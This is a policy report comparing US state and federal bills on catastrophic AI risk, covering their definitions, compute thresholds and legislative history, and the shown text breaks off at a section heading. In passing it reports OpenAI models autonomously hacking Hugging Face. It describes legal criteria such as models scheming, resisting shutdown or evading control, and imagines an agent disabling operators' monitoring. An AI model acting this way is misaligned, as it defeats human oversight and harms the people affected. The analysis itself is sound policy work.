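# Catastrophic-risk provisions in US state AI bills, federal proposals and company commitments

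## The state laws, federal bills and company promises compared here

Since 2024, lawmakers in several US states have written bills to prevent advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from contributing to dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, whether through misuse or because their developers lose control of them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. Congress has not, though members of both parties have put forward at least five proposals. The companies that build these systems have also made promises, and much of what the state laws require began as company practice.

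The laws and bills compared here are a small part of American AI legislation. *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, a bulletin from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislatures, puts the number of AI-related state bills in the thousands, with only a handful each session on catastrophic harm. Most of the others concern particular uses of AI, such as making fake nude images or using surveillance of customers to set prices. The bills on catastrophic harm concern the development of the most powerful systems, before anyone has decided how to use them.

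### Models and developers

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A foundation model is trained on broad data, is general in its output and can be adapted to many tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models because each can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A program trained only to find tumors on chest X-rays is not a foundation model.

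A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that number, and twenty thousand such chips working together would need about two months. A legal cutoff of this kind is called a compute threshold, and it counts the total operations over the whole of training. The usual abbreviation, FLOPs, is easy to misread because engineers also use it for operations per second, which is a measure of speed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of state and international rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this mistake when it spells out the term.

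A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so a company can qualify months before it has anything to sell. A large frontier developer is one above a size threshold, which is $500 million in annual revenue in the three state laws, and it has heavier duties. A hospital or bank that only buys access to a frontier model is neither. CSIS notes that the California and New York laws put obligations only on model developers.

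Developers have much the same duties in each state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A large developer must publish a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must tell the government when something goes seriously wrong. None of the three laws requires a company to get a license before it trains or releases a model.

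### Drafts, laws, orders and promises

News coverage tends to run together texts of very different legal weight, and several of those compared here have no legal force at all.

A bill binds nobody until both chambers of a legislature pass it and the governor or president signs it, or until the legislature overrides a veto. In Congress, a bill usually goes first to a committee, which amends it and votes on it in a session called a markup, and then to the floor of the full chamber. Some proposals are still outlines or discussion drafts, which come before this process. An outline lists what a bill will contain. A discussion draft has full legal wording but, as FedScoop explains, has not been formally introduced. Its sponsors circulate it to collect comments.

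Legislatures often set a signed law to take effect at a later date. As of early December 2026, only California's of the three state laws is in force. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can place duties on private companies only where a statute gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a Korean War statute on industrial production to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, a threshold that state legislators later borrowed. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His own administration came close to a stricter rule in the spring of 2026, after the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software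 vulnerabilities on its own. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order that would allow such models to be released to the public only after they had "been proven safe". The June order instead set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to their models before release.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise. The best-known joint example is the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 AI companies have signed. No agency can fine a company simply for dropping such a promise, unless a state law requires the company to publish its safety rules and follow them.

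### How three states arrived at nearly the same law

The first attempt was SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in California in February 2024. It went well beyond any law enacted so far. According to CSIS, it would have bound developers, providers of computing power and auditors. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a provision that became known as the kill switch. The legislature passed the bill in August over heavy opposition from industry, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

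Newsom's veto message objected mainly to SB 1047's coverage, not its kill switch. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or handled sensitive data. Yet the bill he signed a year later also sets its threshold by training compute, so it has the same gap. It differed in placing lighter duties on developers, which suggests that the burden on developers contributed more to the veto of SB 1047 than Newsom acknowledged in his message.

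Along with the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to report on frontier AI policy. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency and testing by outsiders. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted the first recommendation. In July 2025 the legislature added a duty to retain an outside evaluator, but it removed this from the final text. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It is still the only American law of its kind with any record of operation, which is why Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, expect California's choices to affect the rest of the United States and other countries.

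New York's law has a more confusing history because two quite different texts have carried its name. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, in June 2025, while Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that it then dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in the next session, as New York governors often do. The 2026 amendments rewrote it to follow California's SB 53. As a result, much of the commentary written in 2025 describes provisions that will never apply.

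Illinois moved quickly by comparison, passing SB 315 by overwhelming margins late in its 2026 legislative session. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. The law mostly follows California's and New York's, but it adds an audit requirement that both states had tried and dropped. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo an audit by an independent outside body. MultiState points out that the delay gives prospective auditors about a year and a half to develop expertise that hardly exists yet.

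Three states now share much of the same text, which has begun to look like a national rule made without Congress. MultiState finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms "nearly identical", and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, a process the company calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI's support is some evidence that the burden on it is light. CSIS likewise finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that became law were more modest and close to what leading companies were already doing. The Illinois audit is the clearest exception to this pattern so far.

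Comparisons often include two more state bills. Michigan's HB 4668 would also mandate outside audits. Massachusetts's S. 2630 is closer to SB 53 and would only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside auditor. In June 2026 both were still at an early stage, and CSIS judged the Michigan bill to be far from final approval. Both legislatures' two-year sessions end around the turn of the year, and a bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again in 2027.

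### The federal proposals

The oldest of the pending proposals is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying advanced systems that had not gone through it. The Senate has not voted on it. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that, a year later, the same two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation.

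The Great American AI Act began as a much larger proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Besides frontier models, it covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards. It would also have displaced certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters joined the sponsors in supporting it. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

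Seven weeks later, the sponsors moved the frontier provisions from the larger draft into a stand-alone bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting), with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Franklin. According to the sponsors' summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill sorts developers into tiers by size and sets uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and the assessment of catastrophic risk. Franklin said that it would reach "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. The bill measures size by spending on AI research and development,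 whereas the state laws use revenue.

The bill was still waiting for a markup in late August. Subramanyam wanted one in September, and he wanted to add language on containment, the measures that keep a model inside its test environment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, traces the containment request to an incident that summer in which OpenAI models, acting on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House and none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November, but these do not change H.R. 9925 by themselves, because only a committee or the full House can amend a bill after it is introduced.

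The Hugging Face incident also prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced on the same July day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a system it judged capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This is a stronger, federal version of SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, which helped make that bill so controversial.

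The newest proposal is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November 2026, the same date as Trahan's revisions. The planned bill includes mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports, civil penalties, and a limited emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs called the plan "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could demand more than the federal rule. The three sponsors released the full legal text on 2 December (Targeted News Service, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text*, 2026). It remains a discussion draft.

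### What happens in January 2027

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then expires. Members would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act, the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the AI Kill Switch Act under new numbers, and each would have to start the committee process again. Before then, their best chance is probably to be added to a larger bill that Congress has to pass by the end of the year. The SAFE AI Act will not expire, because it is a draft that nobody has introduced. Its publication in early December makes most sense as preparation for the next Congress.

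That Congress will also have a new Democratic majority, which takes over in January. Two days after the November elections, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, was already asking the new majority to act. The majority party in a chamber chairs its committees and largely decides which bills come to a vote, so a Republican sponsor such as Obernolte will depend more on his Democratic partners.

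It is unclear whether bills that leave states free to go further will now do better. The SAFE AI Act and the Democratic commission's hostility to the June draft suggest they will, but Democrats disagree among themselves. Peters, a backer of the June draft, welcomed the FRONTIER Act in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* because it offered uniform standards instead of fifty different sets of rules. Any bill will also need either the signature of a president whose administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

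The table gives the position in early December 2026, except that the entries for Michigan and Massachusetts date from June.

| Text | Status | Whom it binds or would bind |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers of the largest models; providers of computing power |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones |
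| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, rewritten 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 | As in California |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending | Developers of frontier models |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Pending | Developers of frontier models |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 | Developers of advanced AI systems |
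| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers, in its frontier title |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House, July 2026; revisions proposed in November | Frontier developers, in tiers by size |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Those running systems judged capable of catastrophic harm |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, December 2026 | Frontier developers |
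| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Voluntary, since May 2024 | The 20 companies that signed, in honor only |

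## What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in the three state laws apply only to catastrophic risk. A company can omit any danger outside the definition from its safety framework and published risk assessments.

### The definition in California's SB 53

The text of the law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that something a frontier developer does with a frontier model (its "development, storage, use, or deployment") will "materially contribute" to great harm. Great harm means death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. It must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

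- gives "expert-level assistance" to someone creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves both harm on this scale and at least one of the three kinds of conduct by the model. This excludes a disaster that kills thousands if the model did none of the three things, as well as a model's escape that could not plausibly lead to such harm. Summaries sometimes obscure the need for both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the death toll and the three kinds of conduct in a single list, which reads as though any one of them were enough.

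SB 53's definition covers risks, so a company can face a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. In American law, harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, and a risk is material if it is large enough to affect a sensible decision. SB 53 does not define "foreseeable" or "material" and sets no minimum probability. A developer might reasonably treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic as material, but not the same chance of 51 serious injuries.

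"Materially contribute" is a weaker requirement than "cause". A terrorist who releases a nerve agent is the main cause of the deaths, but the company whose model helped make the agent may still have contributed materially. The definition also includes storage and use, so it covers harm from unreleased models, such as when thieves copy a model's weights from a poorly guarded server or an accident happens during the company's internal work.

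The threshold for people is "more than 50". The natural reading counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet the threshold. The law doesn't define a serious injury.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", so it includes data and software as well as buildings. A separate section excludes any fall in the value of equity (company shares). It is less clear whether sales and wages lost while a system is down count, because they are not damage to property in the ordinary sense. The $1 billion threshold is fixed, so inflation will slowly make it easier to reach. At 3% inflation a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys today. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to several of the law's definitions every year, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

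SB 53 doesn't define "a single incident". An explosion is clearly one incident. But if an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) broke into 300 hospitals over a month using the same method, a court could count the break-ins as one incident or 300. In cases like this, the count would often decide whether the harm reached the threshold.

### The model's conduct

The part on weapons covers only four kinds, so help with guns, ordinary explosives or malicious software does not count. The help must also be "expert-level", another term the law leaves undefined. Policy analyst Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* calls this "a relatively high standard". The requirement probably excludes a model that gives a would-be poisoner vague or elementary advice.

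The short list of crimes leaves out arson, sabotage and manslaughter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds fraud, but the only kind of fraud in the statutes is theft by false pretense, which means obtaining someone's property by lying. Murder and theft both require a guilty state of mind, and the law gives no method for determining whether a machine has one. An agent that kills 60 people by mistakenly opening the wrong valve at a chemical plant has probably not done something that would be murder if a human did it.

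The words "no meaningful human oversight" create a larger gap. A criminal who directs a frontier model through a cyberattack step by step is supervising it, so the part on unsupervised conduct does not cover the attack. The part on weapons does not cover it either, because cyber weapons are not on its list. Such an attack could destroy $3 billion worth of data without being a catastrophic risk under any of the three state laws, unless the model also escaped someone's control. This is a serious omission now that companies are holding back models because they are good at hacking, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

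Evading the control of a developer or user need not involve a weapon or a crime. If an agent running a water system disabled the monitoring its operators relied on, and 60 people died as a result, the case would qualify even if nothing the agent did resembled murder. However, "evading" suggests that the model gets around some restraint, and an agent that crashes or makes an error has not clearly done that.

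### What the definition excludes

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk that might otherwise qualify. One is risk from information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A company can therefore defend its model by pointing to a textbook that gives the same answer, but not to a rival's chatbot. It may be hard to decide whether a model has repeated public information or added to it. For example, a model that gathers facts from forty papers, corrects their errors and arranges them into a working plan has arguably added to what was public.

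The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces lawfully used a frontier model in an attack that killed 60 people, the developer would not have to treat this as a catastrophic risk. The definition has no such exclusion for state or foreign governments.

The remaining exclusion applies when a model operates with other software and does not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

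### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copied this definition almost exactly. Both use California's thresholds, single-incident rule, three kinds of conduct and three exclusions. The visible differences are stylistic, such as New York's spelling out "fifty". Both states also exclude falls in share value, New York in a separate section and Illinois among the penalties in the engrossed bill, the version printed before final passage.

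The wording may not stay identical across states. New York's new AI office must include any recommended changes to the law in an annual report from 2028, and the Illinois emergency management agency must do the same from 2029. Either could propose a new definition of catastrophic risk. California's yearly review does not cover that definition.

California uses two versions of the definition. An earlier draft of SB 53 defined catastrophic risk as arising from a large developer's "foundation model", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislature later narrowed the definition to frontier models in the main part of the law, but the part that protects whistleblowers still refers to foundation models. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though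 the company does not have to mention that danger in its safety framework.

### Earlier and rival state versions

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, went through two quite different definitions. At first, a model had a "hazardous capability" if people could use it to cause certain harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. This would have been hard to apply, because someone would have had to estimate how a criminal would have fared without the model.

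The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced this with "critical harm", which a model had to cause or "materially enable". It was broader than SB 53 in most respects:

- The financial threshold was $500 million, adjusted for inflation, and applied to "damage" in general.
- The threshold for people was "mass casualties", with no number attached.
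- It covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or for a "series" of such attacks.
- Where a model acted with "limited" human oversight, any crime in the state's Penal Code that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence could count.
- A final clause added "other grave harms" of comparable severity.

It was narrower in one way, because a loss of control counted only if it led to a crime or fit the final clause.

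New York also used the term "critical harm" at first. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". It covered the same four kinds of weapons, and crimes that a model committed with "no meaningful human intervention". It had no single-incident rule and no exclusions for public information or share prices.

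The June text protected developers when another person used a model to do harm. The state would have had to show that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that a better design or better security could reasonably have prevented it. Gluck notes that the final law has no such requirement, which makes it easier to connect a developer with a user's crime.

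News reports that mention only the numbers can therefore mislead. New York's threshold for deaths and injuries fell from 100 to more than 50, which made the law stricter, and the amendments explicitly named cyberattacks and evading control. But they also shortened the list of crimes, required the harm to come from one incident and added the exclusions. The June text covered a fraud that robbed a million people separately more clearly than the final law does.

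Michigan's pending HB 4668 keeps the older figures. It uses the term "critical risk" and sets the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion.

### The federal texts

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, adapted the state definition. It kept the figures of 50 people and $1 billion but dropped "single incident", so losses could in principle add up over time. It also dropped every exclusion except the one for lawful federal activity, and its definition of property did not rule out falls in share value. However, it replaced "materially contribute" with a requirement that the harm occur "as a result of" the model's conduct, which probably narrows the definition by requiring a closer causal link.

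In July, the same sponsors reversed most of these changes in a stand-alone bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restores "single incident", "materially contribute", the missing exclusions and the rule on share value. Its weapons provision still differs from the state laws by adding cyber weapons to the list and replacing "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", a phrase kept from the June draft.

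Adding cyber weapons would cover many of the human-directed attacks that are now left out. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", but a program built to destroy data or shut down a power grid would presumably qualify. A developer would then have to consider what a skilled criminal could do with its model, as well as what the model might do unsupervised.

The FRONTIER Act's change from "expert-level" to "not publicly available" is harder to judge. The Act would cover simple but secret advice about a weapon, which a state law would not cover because no expert is needed to give it. But a model that coaches a beginner through published laboratory methods is giving expert-level help, and its developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover this because all the information was already public.

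Freely downloadable models make this problem worse. The bill's exclusion for public information, like those in the state laws, does not count what people can learn from other foundation models as public. But the phrase "not publicly available" has no such limit. Once one company had released a free model that could help to make a weapon, every other developer could argue that such help was publicly available. A few words applying the same limit to this phrase would prevent that, and without them the definition could cover less as dangerous abilities spread.

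The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast sets no death toll or dollar amount. Its main category, "adverse AI incident", includes loss of control, use of a system as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system tries to deceive its operators or avoid their control. It also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or healthy labor markets. A system is out of control if, among other things, it acts against its instructions, changes its own safety limits without permission, pursues goals that its designers did not intend or resists being shut down. Read literally, the first of these criteria covers even minor errors, such as a chatbot answering in English when the user asked for French.

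### Seven test cases

The table applies five versions of the definition to invented cases. In each case, the model is large enough for every law to apply and the developer could have foreseen the harm.

| Case | Three state laws | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nerve agent made with a model's expert help kills 40 people and injures nobody else | No | Probably | No | No | No |
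| Bad medical advice seriously injures 5,000 patients over two years | No | Possibly | Possibly | No | No |
| An unsupervised agent steals $2,000 from each of a million people over a year | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| An unsupervised agent hacks a cloud provider and causes a $2 billion outage | Depends on the type of loss | Probably | Probably | Depends on the type of loss | Depends on the type of loss |
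| An unsupervised agent causes the same outage by installing a faulty update | No | Only if grossly negligent or worse | Only if grossly negligent or worse | No | No |
| An agent's cyberattack does little direct damage but cuts a company's share value by $5 billion | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| A model repeats published weapons instructions, and an attack kills 200 people | No | No | Possibly | No | No |

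The nerve agent case is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Forty deaths alone are too few to meet the state laws' threshold, but a poison that kills 40 people will usually put many more in hospital, and 11 serious injuries would bring the total to 51. The state laws also cover the risk of harm on that scale, even if an attack causes less. If the same attack could easily have killed 400 people in a busier place, the developer faced a catastrophic risk, and its safety framework should have dealt with it. Lawyers could still disagree over whether the attack itself was catastrophic, which affects whether the company must report it. Under SB 1047, a court would have had to decide whether 40 deaths were "mass casualties".

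Under the single-incident rule, the 5,000 injuries from the medical advice do not count together. Even if they did, the case would not qualify, because giving bad advice is not help with a weapon, a cyberattack, one of the listed crimes or an escape from control. For the same reason, the June draft does not cover the case either, although it has no single-incident rule. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act might have covered it, but only if a human giving the same advice would have committed a crime of recklessness or gross negligence.

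The thefts are different because theft is on every list. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold in the state laws, so whether the thefts qualify under those laws depends on whether a million small thefts by one agent count as a single incident. The wording suggests they don't, although a prosecutor could argue that one agent following one plan was one continuing event. This question wouldn't matter under the June draft.

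Whether the outages count depends more on their cause than on their cost. Breaking into a cloud provider is a cyberattack, so the agent's conduct qualifies, but the loss may not. If the attack destroyed $2 billion worth of data, the harm is well over the threshold. If most of the $2 billion came from cancelled flights and lost sales, the developer could argue that little property had been damaged. An agent that had permission to install updates and installed a bad one has neither attacked anyone nor evaded control. Its mistake falls outside the state laws however large the loss, though it might count as a threat to critical infrastructure under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

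The share-price rule exists because market value moves easily. A 1% drop in the shares of a company worth $100 billion is a paper loss of $1 billion, so without the rule, a small cyberattack followed by a bad day on the stock market could reach the threshold. The June draft left this possibility open because shares are intangible property. Even the stricter texts exclude only equity, which leaves unclear whether losses count when an attack lowers the price of bonds or cryptocurrency.

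Nearly every version of the definition excludes weapons instructions that are already published. SB 1047 would have excluded information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably find, which would have protected developers less than the enacted state laws do when the source is an obscure journal. The original RAISE Act had no such exclusion, but the state would still have struggled to prove that the developer was a substantial factor in an attack if the attacker could have found the same instructions in a library.

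### The dispute over a narrow definition

In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislators described the law as a first step aimed at the worst outcomes. They kept its scope small because they wanted to warn the public about serious risks from the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies. They also accepted that models behind the frontier might become dangerous later and that further legislation might then be necessary.

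Another argument for a high threshold is that courts can deal with ordinary harms afterwards. If a product injures ten people, they can sue and the company can pay. After an engineered pandemic, the company might be unable to pay, and compensation would not help the dead, so there is a stronger case for requiring precautions in advance. This argument is weaker for property damage than for mass deaths, because the largest developers could pay a judgment of $1 billion.

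A short list also makes the law more predictable than a broad clause like SB 1047's "other grave harms." In the comments on *Guide to SB 1047*, one reader argued that courts could easily stretch those words to situations the bill's supporters did not have in mind, while another offered to bet that judges would keep to the text. A company writing a safety framework would have had to guess which of them was right. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create even more doubt, because a developer can't easily test a model before release for its effect on healthy labor markets.

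Critics can reply that the definition leaves out many of the harms people are most likely to suffer. Suppose a model helped with one poisoning a month and each killed 40 people. The total would be 480 deaths a year, more than nine times the threshold, but no single attack would reach it. The definition also leaves out slow harms, such as damage to mental health or thousands of small frauds.

Defenders of the narrow definition can point out that other laws still apply, which partly answers the objection. All three statutes provide that their duties add to existing ones. Victims can still sue for negligence, prosecutors can still bring charges, and the legislature can pass separate laws on chatbots or medical advice, as many states are doing. Cities have less freedom to fill the gaps. California bars new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but leaves room for local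 rules on other harms. Illinois reserves all regulation of frontier models to the state.

But those other laws mostly apply after someone has been hurt. The main benefit of the catastrophic-risk laws is early information, because they require a company to look for a danger, record what it finds and publish a summary. If a danger falls outside the definition, nobody gets that information unless the company volunteers it. The definition would matter even more under the FRONTIER Act, where licensed verifiers would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, without counting lesser harms.

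The case for limiting the kinds of conduct is therefore stronger than the case for the single-incident rule. Without a list, a developer would have to study every way a general-purpose product could hurt people. But the June draft kept the list while allowing harms to add up, and it was still narrow. It would have covered the million thefts and the monthly poisonings, provided that the model's help was not publicly available, but not bad medical advice or lost jobs. The remaining practical objection is that investigators would have to show that many scattered harms came from the same model. That would be difficult in some cases, but the requirement that the model contribute materially to the harm already puts the burden of proof on whoever brings the case.

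## Which AI models are covered

A developer that stays below the threshold of 10^26 operations has no duties under the three state laws or the FRONTIER Act, however dangerous its models may be.

### Counting the operations

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) counts "integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations work on whole numbers, while floating-point operations work on numbers that can include fractions. Low-precision and high-precision operations count equally, and chip speed does not affect the total.

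Nobody counts the operations one at a time. For a language model, engineers usually estimate them with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers, most of which are weights. A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, such as the extra arithmetic for long passages.

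Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. With 16.5 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, so the developer could avoid coverage by using 3% less text.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. But if the developer then uses another 6 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts.

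SB 53 counts this later work because the total includes any "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. If only the first training run counted, a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping that run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and labeling all later training as fine-tuning. In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer from the start of training if it intends to pass the threshold. The company in the second example would have duties from the first day if it had planned the reinforcement learning from the start.

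The formula fits reinforcement learning less well because the model uses many of the operations to generate attempts, at about two operations per parameter for each token. SB 53's wording seems broad enough to include these operations. It is less clear whether a developer must also count the operations another model uses to write training examples.

Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The formula counts only these active parameters, because the others do no arithmetic for that token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would have taken eighteen times as many operations.

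Engineers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of training. In practice, chips run well below their advertised speed. Twenty thousand chips rated at a thousand trillion operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in about two months at full speed, but would take nearly five months at a realistic 40% of that speed.

### From a cost test to compute alone

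For SB 1047 to cover a model, its training had to cost more than $100 million as well as meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. This cost test would have raised the effective threshold as computing became cheaper. Suppose an hour on one of the chips just described costs $2. At 40% of full speed, 10^26 operations would then cost about $140 million. If the price fell to $1, the same training would cost $70 million and the bill would not cover the model.

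Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for the result if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations (10^25 according to CSIS) and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same two tests for large models. According to Gluck, it also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model can come close to the larger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost.

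CSIS traces the distillation rule to alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable model released in January 2025. But the rule may not have covered R1, because although CSIS calls it a distilled model, the research group Epoch AI lists it in its model database as a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3. New York later dropped the rule. CSIS suggests the state probably did so because other techniques might also produce small and powerful models.

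The enacted laws define a frontier model only by its generality and training compute. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE text, and the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315 both repeat California's definition. The FRONTIER Act repeats it with small changes, although the copy on Representative Trahan's website prints the compute threshold as "10✖26" instead of 10^26. Michigan's pending HB 4668 uses cost instead of compute, and would cover models that took more than $5 million of computing, from developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for their models in the past year.

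### Cheap, distilled, modified and unreleased models

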